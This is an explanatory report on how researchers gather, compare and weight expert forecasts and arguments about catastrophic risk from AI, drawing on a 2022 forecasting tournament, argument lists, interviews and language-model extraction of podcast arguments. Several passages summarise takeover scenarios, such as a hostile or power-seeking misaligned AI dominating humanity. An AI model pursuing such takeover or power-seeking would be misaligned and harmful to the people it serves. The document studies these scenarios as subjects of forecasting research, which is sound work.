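# Surveying and weighting arguments in expert forecasts of catastrophic risk

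## Why forecasts of catastrophe are contested and why arguments matter

Forecasts of catastrophic risk are probabilities that people assign to global disasters, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI systems. Governments and funders use them to decide which dangers deserve money and attention. A 2022 US law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks over the next 30 years (Van Abel, Yonekura et al., 2024). Most of these dangers have no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so forecasters have to rely on informed judgement, and well-informed people disagree about how likely the disasters are.

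In 2022, during the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among the 29 AI experts and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters, who are generalists with top records of accuracy on short-range questions. Participants argued with one another and wrote down their reasons. The medians below come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

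| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The experts' figure is about eight times as high, but the difference is less than three percentage points. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with an economist who helped to run the tournament, discusses which comparison to use. The ratio matters for calculating expected losses, because they are proportional to the probability. With eight billion people alive, 3% means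 240 million expected deaths and 0.38% means about 30 million. The absolute levels matter for keeping a risk below a ceiling, such as 1%.

Both medians come from expert elicitation, a planned way of getting probabilities or other quantities from people, together with their reasons. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. Superforecasters have strong forecasting records, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions with answers a year or two away, but may know little about the subject. The rationale is the written explanation a forecaster or team gives for a probability. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one, and the method can change the result a good deal. If three forecasters answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their median is 1% and their mean is 3.7%.

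### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Some of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from people answering different questions. In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included a fall in the population to below 5,000. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a wider term, "existential catastrophe", to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would qualify, even with millions of survivors. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%, which is not directly comparable with the tournament's 3% and 0.38% because the definitions and periods differ. Van Abel and colleagues use the similar term "existential risk" for human extinction alone.

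Forecasts of AI risk depend nearly as much on the definition used as on who is forecasting. The AI experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 is four times their median for extinction, and for the superforecasters the factor is between five and six. Comparing the experts' 12% for catastrophe with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction would suggest a thirtyfold disagreement, but much of that gap would come from the difference in definitions. Forecasters who share a definition may still disagree, but without one nobody can tell whether they do. When Karger and his co-organisers reviewed the earlier literature on AI risk, they found definitions that ranged from people being annoyed by AI to AI killing everyone. They spent about six months writing their own, some of them three pages long.

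### Why the usual checks fail

Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked the way a weather forecaster can check a hundred forecasts of a 70% chance of rain, by counting how many of those days were wet. Waiting to see whether extinction happens would also settle little.

Suppose someone in 2022 found 3% and 0.38% equally credible as the true chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. If extinction happened, hardly anyone would be left to revise that judgment. If humanity survived, the person should revise it by less than one percentage point. Survival had a probability of 97% on the higher figure and 99.62% on the lower one, so by Bayes' rule their credence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to 0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97), or about 50.7%.

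Small probabilities are also hard to judge. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, cite psychological research in which people gave too much weight to a near-zero chance when a question drew their attention to it, and otherwise underweighted or ignored it. A median of 0.38% may therefore partly reflect the fact that forecasters were asked. Karger and his colleagues also expect accuracy to fall towards chance as the horizon lengthens. In Tetlock's early tournaments, accuracy fell fastest among specialists committed to one big theory when they forecast five years ahead in their own field. Tetlock's explanation was that distant feedback lets people lean on theory because they do not expect to be proved wrong soon. Five years is much shorter than eighty, so this result is a reason for caution about experts on AI or nuclear war, but it hardly measures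 their accuracy.

Accuracy on questions that resolve soon has so far given little guidance about whose long-range forecasts to trust. By 2025 the organisers could score participants on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts working within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. Both groups had underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts were also less wrong on the other AI benchmarks, but across participants the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. Karger had expected something like this. He says in the interview that it is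 very hard to tell, at the start of a curve, whether the line will stay flat or turn exponential, so people with opposite views of 2100 can give much the same forecast for next year.

The two groups agree when history supplies a rate. Domain experts and superforecasters both gave a probability of about 0.004% for extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid strike. This is evidence against the idea that experts inflate every small probability. It is weaker evidence that the groups reason alike, since people who look up the same asteroid statistics will reach similar estimates. No such statistics exist for AI or nuclear war, and the groups disagree about both. The experts' median probability of extinction from nuclear war was 0.5%, while the superforecasters' was 0.07%.

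### Weighting people and weighting arguments

If outcomes cannot show which forecasts are right, the forecasts have to be judged some other way. Karger and colleagues start from this difficulty in their 2022 proposal, writing that long-term debates are "prone to stall out because we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". Older-style forecasting tournaments reward people for accurate probabilities on events that resolve soon, but not for finding the question that matters or giving an explanation that helps other people think. A forecaster can also reach an accurate probability from a bad theory, or miss despite having a sound one.

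One way to combine conflicting forecasts is to decide how much weight each group of forecasters gets. With equal weights, the average of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 1.69%. If the experts get three times the weight of the superforecasters, the average rises to about 2.3%, and if the weights are reversed, it drops to about 1%. The method is quick and requires no knowledge of AI. According to Karger, the case for superforecasters is their record of accuracy, though in fairly ordinary times, and the case for experts is that they may be the only people who can follow a technology that changes this fast.

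His main caution, however, is that any weighted average falls between the two medians, and the truth may lie outside that range. Both groups' estimates could be too high if people are bad at telling one in a thousand from one in a million. Recruitment could also have biased either median. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, which would leave the remaining superforecasters more worried than superforecasters in general. The most alarmed experts may also have stayed out, because they felt they had more urgent things to do than spend fifty hours on a tournament. Karger is less concerned about this second possibility because the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys.

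The other way is to weight arguments by judging which reasons should move a forecast, and how far, regardless of who gave them. In Hadshar's summary of the tournament's rationales, sceptics wrote that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied, in effect, that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Readers can assess both claims without knowing who made them. The point about remote places matters a lot for forecasts of extinction but hardly at all for forecasts of catastrophe, because an attack could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching those places. An average of 3% and 0.38% doesn't show this difference.

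Examining forecasters' reasoning can also show what they disagree about. The two groups were not very far apart on when advanced AI, defined by a list of specific capabilities, would arrive. The experts said 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. They differed much more on what would follow. The experts gave a 25% probability that growth in world output would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. So an apparent dispute about how fast the technology will improve may really be about what economies and governments do with it, and collecting evidence on that would be a better way to narrow the gap.

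Policymakers also have a practical interest in the reasons behind forecasts. US intelligence agencies experimented with crowd forecasts and prediction markets, which produced accurate predictions, but the agencies did not build them into their internal reporting. Karger, drawing on research by Michael Horowitz and co-authors, attributes this partly to bureaucracy and poor incentives, and partly to decision-makers who wanted to examine the explanation behind a number before they relied on it. That seems reasonable, because an official can't tell from a bare probability of 3% which policy would reduce it.

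Arguments are harder to weight than people because an argument can be persuasive but wrong, and a reader may count the same consideration twice if it appears in two wordings. To address the first problem, Karger and colleagues propose tournaments in which a team earns credit for an explanation only if it makes other forecasters more accurate. They admit that a winning explanation might still turn out to have reduced accuracy. For questions that never resolve, they would reward forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, a method called reciprocal scoring, but they concede that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception. Their paper is a plan, and they acknowledge that its projected benefits are guesses. In one illustration, ordinary expert advice cuts a 10% risk of extinction to 8%, and the full set of new methods cuts it to 5.7%, but neither figure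 comes from an experiment.

The tournament paid for good rationales and gave participants four months to argue, but neither side materially moved the other, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since any embarrassing result was far in the future. The median could also have stayed flat because each side had heard the other's best arguments years before, or because most of the discussion never touched the premise on which they differed. To choose among these explanations, a researcher needs to know which arguments each person encountered and how each argument affected that person's forecast.

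### From a list of arguments to a weighted forecast

Researchers who want that kind of record first collect the argument about remote places and its rivals into a representative set, a list meant to cover the lines of reasoning that informed people on every side actually hold. A list that included the remote islands but left out engineered pathogens would bias readers towards low numbers. The researchers then decide how much text to show and in what order, since few forecasters will read everything. In an argument survey, readers rate each argument or give a probability before and after reading it.

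A low rating does not show which part of an argument the reader objected to, so the next step is to break the argument into premises. This one has at least three: that some people live in places that are hard to reach, that killing them would take an AI system a great deal of effort, and that the system would gain too little to justify that effort. Someone who expects a pathogen to spread by itself will reject the second premise but may accept the others. Once the premises are listed, a group can discuss them and estimate again, with a better chance that its members are arguing about the same thing.

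Some differences will remain after the discussion, and the researchers then look for cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast or narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. For example, whether a pathogen could reach isolated populations is a crux for the sceptic only if learning the answer would change the sceptic's forecast. People are often attached to points that turn out to have very little effect on their forecasts.

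The remaining step is to weight the experts themselves. A decision-maker may still need a single number, and the experts will still differ in knowledge and past accuracy. One advantage of weighting them at this stage rather than at the outset is that the weights can reflect who had considered the pathogen before answering 0.38%, as well as job titles and past scores.

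## Collecting a representative set of arguments

Before anyone can weigh the arguments about a catastrophic risk, someone has to list them. For AI, this work is still incomplete. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, says that researchers lack data on which safety arguments and scenarios experts find most plausible. Several groups have compiled lists, drawing on different people and using different methods. The lists do not match, partly because a list can represent a debate in more than one way.

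### What "representative" can mean

The list of arguments depends heavily on the compiler's aim. One compiler may want to include every line of reasoning that informed people use, once each. Another may want to give arguments space in proportion to how many people hold them, as an opinion poll does with answers. A third may want to present each side at its strongest, as in a court case.

How much space an argument gets depends on whether a list is meant to cover every argument, reflect how many experts support each one, or present the strongest case on each side. Suppose a researcher asks 100 experts for their main reason for expecting, or not expecting, AI to cause human extinction. Fifty say that AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human ones, thirty that developers will catch dangerous behaviour in testing, nineteen that AI progress will stall, and one that isolated populations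 would survive whatever happened. A list that covers every argument would have four entries of equal length. A ten-item list in proportion to support would have five versions of the argument about goals, three about testing, two about stalled progress and none about isolated populations. A list of the strongest cases would have one argument on each side, and the researcher might well choose isolated populations for the sceptics, because that argument is hard to answer when the question is about extinction.

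Coverage seems the right aim when collecting arguments, because researchers can't later recover an argument they never recorded. If they have a full list and note how many people hold each argument, they can work out the proportional version later and ask good advocates to strengthen each argument. Proportions also depend on whose opinions the researchers count, and machine learning researchers, safety researchers and forecasters would give different proportions.

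### Lists that editors write

The quickest method is for a few well-read people to write the list themselves. Grace and Young (2024) did this in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, written for AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI. Each entry has a short name, and most also have numbered premises, a few counterarguments and the names of people who have discussed the argument favourably. Their "second species" argument is roughly as follows.

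1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better.
2. A new "species" with better abilities than ours would therefore come to dominate us in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

Grace and Young name Joe Carlsmith, Richard Ngo, Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom as proponents of this argument. In response, they suggest that human dominance may come more from culture and stored knowledge than from individual intelligence. They also point out that elephants are far cleverer than beetles but don't obviously dominate them, and that powerful countries don't usually wipe out weaker ones.

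The names are the evidence that informed people hold the arguments. The list has 20 such attributions, covering 13 people. Young gives an 80% probability that a given person endorsed the argument when quoted, so about four of the 20 are probably wrong. Two entries, one on AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands and one on expert opinion, name no proponent.

AI Impacts cautions that the ten arguments on the list often do not point to independent scenarios or rest on independent evidence, and that some describe the same path to the same catastrophe using different concepts.

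Sceptics are the main group missing from the collection. All ten arguments conclude that AI is dangerous, and sceptical reasoning appears only in the replies, with at most three per entry. The collection omits the arguments that remote populations would survive and that advanced AI is a very long way off. AI Impacts keeps a separate bibliography of writing against existential risk from AI, but one that does not break the arguments into premises. The compilers' own views may have contributed to the shortage of sceptical arguments. In a draft page, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, AI Impacts judges that the balance of evidence appears to suggest a substantial risk, though no single argument is conclusive.

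Editors also decide what such a list leaves out. An early draft of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* excluded evidence from opinion, while the finished version includes expert opinion as its tenth argument. Editors need other people to check whether their list is complete. They can show it to people who already have a forecast and ask whether it includes their main reason. Grace and Young invited comments, and one reader who was worried about AI replied "you're not done finding arguments" under *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

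### Interviews

Interviews reach people who would never publish their reasons. *Interviews* presents Vael Gates's conversations with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and took the other five on recommendation. Eighty-three researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts.

*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes in which Gates presented some arguments for risk and asked for reactions. One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five researchers called this argument valid at some point, and another 40 gave other answers but never called it valid. Common objections were that developers would solve the problem in the normal course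 of their work, that testing would catch it, that humans have the same problem with one another, and that nobody needs perfect alignment.

The collection is good for finding objections but not new reasons for concern, because Gates supplied most of those reasons. Seventeen researchers did say they worried more about people misusing AI. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), so many of the objections may be first reactions. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, which suggests that the interviews changed some of the opinions being recorded. The sample also leaves out nearly everyone outside machine learning, including the people who would know most about pathogens or military command.

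*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR AI, reports 17 interviews with a nearly opposite group, AI safety experts. Between March 2023 and February 2024, they answered open questions, such as whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They had to supply their own stories, so their answers varied more. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two, argued that language models have turned out to be good at understanding what people mean, whereas the machines in the takeover story misread every request. Nora Belrose put the probability of takeover at about 1% and of permanent extreme inequality at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems embedded in banking and law would not reliably follow social and legal rules, and that people would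 stop trusting the institutions that depended on these systems. Her argument has no clear counterpart among the ten arguments from AI Impacts.

The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so the seven people who accepted the takeover story are only those who held the view and thought it worth mentioning. The other ten did not necessarily reject it. Seven is therefore a minimum, and minimums cannot be used to set the shares in a proportional list.

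The interviewer looked for a range of opinions and backgrounds, senior people, and people who were easy to reach. Everyone invited already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Many interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early AI safety organisation, but nobody from it was available for an interview.

In interviews, a compiler can judge completeness by counting the new arguments each conversation adds, and stop when several in a row add none. Small samples can easily miss uncommon arguments. If 5% of a population hold an argument and would mention it when asked, 17 random interviews will miss it with probability 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. With 92 random interviews, the probability is below 1%. For an argument that only 1% hold, even 92 interviews will miss it about 40% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide for the 17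 safety experts, who were not a random sample, but they show why a list meant to be comprehensive should not rely only on a small set of interviews.

### Forecasters' written reasons

The 2022 tournament produced a different kind of raw material. Its teams had to write a rationale that summarised the main arguments behind their members' forecasts, and Hadshar's summary merged these texts into a single digest, with quotations from the teams in the footnotes. The digest sorts the arguments under six headings:

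- whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time
- whether it would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe
- whether it would have an incentive to do so
- whether it would emerge suddenly
- whether it would be misaligned
- whether humans would empower it

The summary presents timing and mechanism as the core of the debate and gives arguments for and against a high risk under each heading. On whether humans would empower AI, for example, sceptics wrote that people would see the danger of handing over critical systems and that regulation would work. Worried forecasters replied that the efficiency gains would be too large to refuse, that regulation would fail, and that very fast progress would make it hard for people to stay in control.

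This arrangement gives sceptics equal standing, which AI Impacts' list does not. The arguments also come from people who had to defend numerical forecasts, which probably discouraged them from raising points that made no difference to a forecast. But much could have been lost, because each team condensed its discussion and the digest then condensed the teams' summaries. One participant recalled that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion. The digest also lacks arguments from people who declined to enter the tournament, and anything forecasters learned after 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

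A compiler could test whether the digest is complete by adding one team's arguments at a time. If the last few teams add nothing new, the digest probably covers these participants' arguments. But the teams had all received the same background material, including earlier estimates of AI risk, which may have led them to make the same arguments.

### Extraction by language models

All these methods take a lot of human time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to collect arguments from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a public record too long for most people to read. Its interviews typically last two to three hours, and they covered nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

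The models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. They then extracted conclusions and their premises from each summary, and labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances, with a median of five premises per chain of reasoning.

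The models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, compared permanent control of a superintelligent AI to keeping a hugely complex program free of bugs for a century. His argument depends on the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept such a program free of bugs indefinitely.

Koçak and colleagues then looked for the premises on which optimists and pessimists disagree. They paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, which left 9,182 pairs after they removed those from the same speaker. The models classified 7,526 of these as pairs that one person could not hold together. The models then searched those pairs for root disagreements, which are disagreements that would remain even if the two speakers resolved all their others. The table compares the four most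 common types with each type's share of all the premises in the paired arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims cause the most disagreement overall, while forecasts cause the most relative to how often speakers make them. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a prominent optimist, disagree on seven points, four of which derive from one forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Koçak and colleagues find the overall pattern encouraging, because evidence can settle causal and predictive disputes more easily than disputes about values. That may be optimistic for forecasts about 2100, which nobody can check soon.

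Two doctoral students tested the extraction by working through 30 summaries themselves and then examining the models' version. In the first round, on output from November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains, and they had found arguments that the models missed. In the second round, on output from June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found no invented content. This is fairly strong evidence that the models represent the summaries faithfully. It is weaker evidence that they represent the podcast faithfully, because the students worked from summaries and could not see what those had left out. The second round also reused the same 30 summaries, so it was an easier test than a fresh sample would have been.

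The method leaves out anyone Fridman did not invite and any argument his guests would make only in private. Koçak and colleagues also catalogued the causal mechanisms on each side and counted the speakers who supported each one. For existential risk, they listed 38 mechanisms on one side and 32 on the other. Twelve speakers supported the most prominent pessimistic mechanism, a misaligned superintelligence with no place for humans in its goals. A catalogue of mechanisms does not easily accommodate an argument like that of the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses claims of existential risk as unfalsifiable. A researcher could test the catalogue's completeness by building it from the earlier episodes and counting the new mechanisms in the later ones.

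### When two arguments count as one

AI Impacts lists ten arguments for concern, while the podcast catalogues list dozens of mechanisms. Some of that gap comes from different sources, but much of it comes from decisions about which arguments to merge. For example, in the two rounds of checking, the same 30 summaries yielded 109 chains of reasoning under one version of the procedure and 200 under the next.

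A workable rule is to list two arguments separately if a sensible reader could reject one and still accept the other. AI Impacts' argument about competent AI agents has the premise that humans will fail to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. The second-species argument has no premise about goals. Someone who expects developers to get the goals right can therefore reject the first argument, but still has to explain why being dominated by a more capable species would be safe. The two count as separate arguments even though they may describe the same future.

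The compiler of the tournament digest merged arguments more freely, combining points from five teams into a single entry on remote populations. One team gave figures of two million people in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another wrote that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down such people than to exterminate raccoons, since neither threatens it. A third argued that one fully isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive even the most extreme bioweapon. If an AI wanted everyone dead, the raccoon argument would fail, but the argument about the isolated tribe would be unaffected. A reader who sees only the merged entry cannot tell which of these points to accept or reject.

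Koçak and colleagues group arguments by causal mechanism, which suits their aim of giving a short overview of each side. Gates's analysis used tags, and the most common objection was that researchers will solve alignment in the normal course of development, but Gates warned that this tag covered very different responses. Splitting arguments more finely also has a drawback, because near-duplicates can be counted twice. The best compromise is probably a two-level list that groups closely related versions under one heading and lets readers respond to either the heading or a specific version.

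The merging rule also affects any estimate of how many arguments are missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and a compiler could do the same with arguments. If one team finds 20 arguments, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. The estimate tends to be too low, because both teams easily find the famous arguments and tend to miss the obscure ones. Generous merging can lower it further by counting near-matches as matches.

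### Lists of arguments and lists of scenarios

A scenario is a course of events, such as a war that AI makes worse. An argument gives reasons for thinking that something will or will not happen. People often mix the two, and several interviewees gave their reasons for concern by telling a story. But several arguments can support one scenario, and some arguments, such as the appeal to expert opinion, do not describe any scenario.

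Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, show what a scenario list can do. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers and received 75 replies. The survey described five scenarios:

- a single hostile AI system that rapidly becomes able to dominate the world
- many AI systems that learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically
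- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals in place of what people care about
- a war made worse by AI
- deliberate misuse

Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and gave the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. The median for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, but individuals differed widely, and for every scenario at least one person answered 70% or more.

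Probabilities of this kind make sense for scenarios because a catastrophe has to happen in some way, so the probabilities of the options can add up to 100%. Arguments can't be treated this way, since several can be sound at once. The scenario answers, however, contain no information about the size of the risk. Someone who puts existential catastrophe from AI at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 50% could fill in Clarke and colleagues' survey identically, and only their arguments would show why they differ.

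Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios because earlier discussions had featured them most, so theirs is also an editors' list. Their sixth option, "other scenarios", received the highest median, 20%. Most of the alternatives that respondents described in their comments had never been written up publicly. The 20% is a rough measure of how incomplete the experts thought the list was. An argument survey could get a similar measure by asking readers, after the last argument, how much of their forecast rests on reasons missing from the list.

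## Building a reading list for forecasters

Few forecasters will read every argument researchers collect. The podcast catalogue by Koçak and colleagues lists 70 mechanisms for existential risk alone, so someone has to choose what forecasters read before they give a probability.

A reading list gives participants common facts and definitions, so their forecasts are less likely to differ because one person doesn't know something. It also shows them views they would not have looked for. One superforecaster in the 2022 tournament recalled a colleague who thought it was a big mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. He pointed the colleague to Judea Pearl's mathematical work on cause and effect, and the colleague began to think the problem might be solvable. Others suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get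 them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

### What the builder has to choose

The builder of a reading list makes at least six choices:

- how long the readings are
- who wrote them, and whether participants see the names
- how technical they are
- what order they come in
- how much space each side gets
- whether the list includes earlier forecasts

The length of a reading list affects who finishes the study. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question, partly because of the time needed to read up on a new field. The organisers asked people to focus on at least 15 questions. At that pace, the first forecasts alone would take more than 22 hours. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with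 19% of the superforecasters. Reading was only one of the demands on them, but a long packet will tend to retain people who already find the subject absorbing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, forecasting and discussion, but few busy experts could match that.

There is less evidence on the other choices. Most of what exists on authors and technical level comes from one small pilot.

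### What machine learning researchers liked

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, December 2022) reports ratings from about 28 researchers. Gates and Burns picked people at random from those who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. Each person read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

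Gates and Burns chose the materials from a longer list, based on their sense of what researchers and people in AI safety would respond to. They favoured short pieces, mostly ones written for machine learning researchers, and added a few of other kinds. The table gives the overall ranking, which combines the three ratings, and the order in which people read the pieces.

| Overall rank | Material | Reading order |
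|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" (introduction and first three posts) | 2nd |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | 6th |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 1st, with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7th |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1st, with Bowman |
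| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (talk) | 5th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4th |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | 3rd |

Gates and Burns concluded that the researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to philosophical ones. In written comments, respondents repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fears or existential risk. Carlsmith's talk, on the same subject as his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), contains most of what they objected to. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, tend to like the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, and Gates and Burns think highly of all three.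 So the people who assemble a packet may be poor judges of how outsiders will respond to it.

The exact ranking is less reliable than the broad pattern. The two best-liked pieces had mean ratings of 5.7 and 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time even if the true means were equal. That calculation assumes that different people rated each piece, but the same people rated both, so a paired test would have suited the data better. Gates had not expected the difference to be significant.

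Respondents also all read the pieces in the same order. Carlsmith's talk came straight after Steinhardt's posts, which they liked best, and it may have suffered from the contrast, but there is no way to tell from a single order. Respondents could also see the authors' names. A commenter proposed repeating the study with the names swapped, so that the unpopular pieces appeared under the names of well-known machine learning researchers. Gates doubted that they would have the money or the access to researchers to try it, but already thought it fairly clear that status mattered. Gates's own talk is a partial exception, since it ranked second although Gates is not an AI researcher.

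### Popular readings and the contested claim

Several commenters objected that the winning piece hardly argues for the claim in dispute. Steinhardt's posts are mainly about how AI systems change in kind as they get bigger. One commenter said they make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. Another pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won on these three questions. Someone who built a reading list from the top of the ranking might therefore leave out the argument the list was meant to convey, and still record that readers found the list persuasive.

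The objection is a good one, though the ranking does not fully support it. Gates's talk came second even though it deals with alignment and existential risk throughout, so respondents did not mark down everything on the subject. But the talk reports what other machine learning researchers think, including their objections, and a person can enjoy that without accepting the case for concern.

Gates agreed that the pieces differed in content as well as presentation, and that the write-up had not made this clear. Gates thought it was still an open question how much researchers need to think about existential risk to do useful alignment work, and that nobody had data on what they go on to think after different readings. Another critic complained that the study seemed to assume the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. Gates referred that critic to the objections gathered in the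 2022 interviews.

These replies are reasonable if the aim is to interest researchers in safety work. They help less with a reading list for forecasters, who need to read the contested claim even if they end up rejecting it. Agreement is an especially bad basis for choosing texts, because it favours those that match what readers already believe. Whether readers like a text or find it informative is more useful, but only for deciding between two versions of the same argument. If Carlsmith's case for concern belongs in the packet and readers find his talk too philosophical, the builder can commission a more technical version. Replacing it with Steinhardt's posts would give readers a different argument.

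### Earlier forecasts as anchors

Whether to include earlier forecasts is the hardest of the six choices. Someone new to a subject would reasonably want to know what people who had studied it concluded. But earlier forecasts can also cause anchoring, where people give estimates closer to a number they have just seen.

The tournament's briefing on AI listed earlier forecasts and survey results. A reader of the tournament report gave them as 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven were 5%, and the reader asked whether it was a coincidence that the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was close to that, at 3%.

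Some participants had noticed something similar. One, who had put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others took Ord's 10% as the "doomer" position and did not want to look even crazier by going above it. If so, the figure worked as a ceiling, and the experts' median may be too low. Another participant thought that about an eighth of his group had imitated Carlsmith's forecast with their own numbers. In May 2022, a month before the tournament opened, Carlsmith had added a note to his report raising his estimate to above 10%.

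There are other explanations for the experts' 3%. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and discussion of AI risk is common in that movement. Many of the experts may have held views close to the listed figures before they read the briefing. The superforecasters had the same material and gave a median of 0.38%, less than a tenth of the most common figure on the list, so the list did not keep everyone's estimates near 5%. It could still have raised the superforecasters' estimates from something lower.

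The tournament had no comparison group that answered without the list, so its results cannot separate anchoring from prior opinion. The resemblance to earlier surveys, which reassured Karger, is only weak evidence against anchoring, because anchoring would produce the same resemblance if the briefing listed results from such surveys.

The organisers also surveyed members of the public. Among 912 college graduates, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, the organisers gave people ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president, then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to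 1 in 30 million.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the format of the answer, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement were split. One thought the format mattered most, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. Another blamed the very small probabilities in the examples, and suggested asking again in the 1-in-X format with ordinary ones, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die. That experiment would be easy to run and would probably settle the question.

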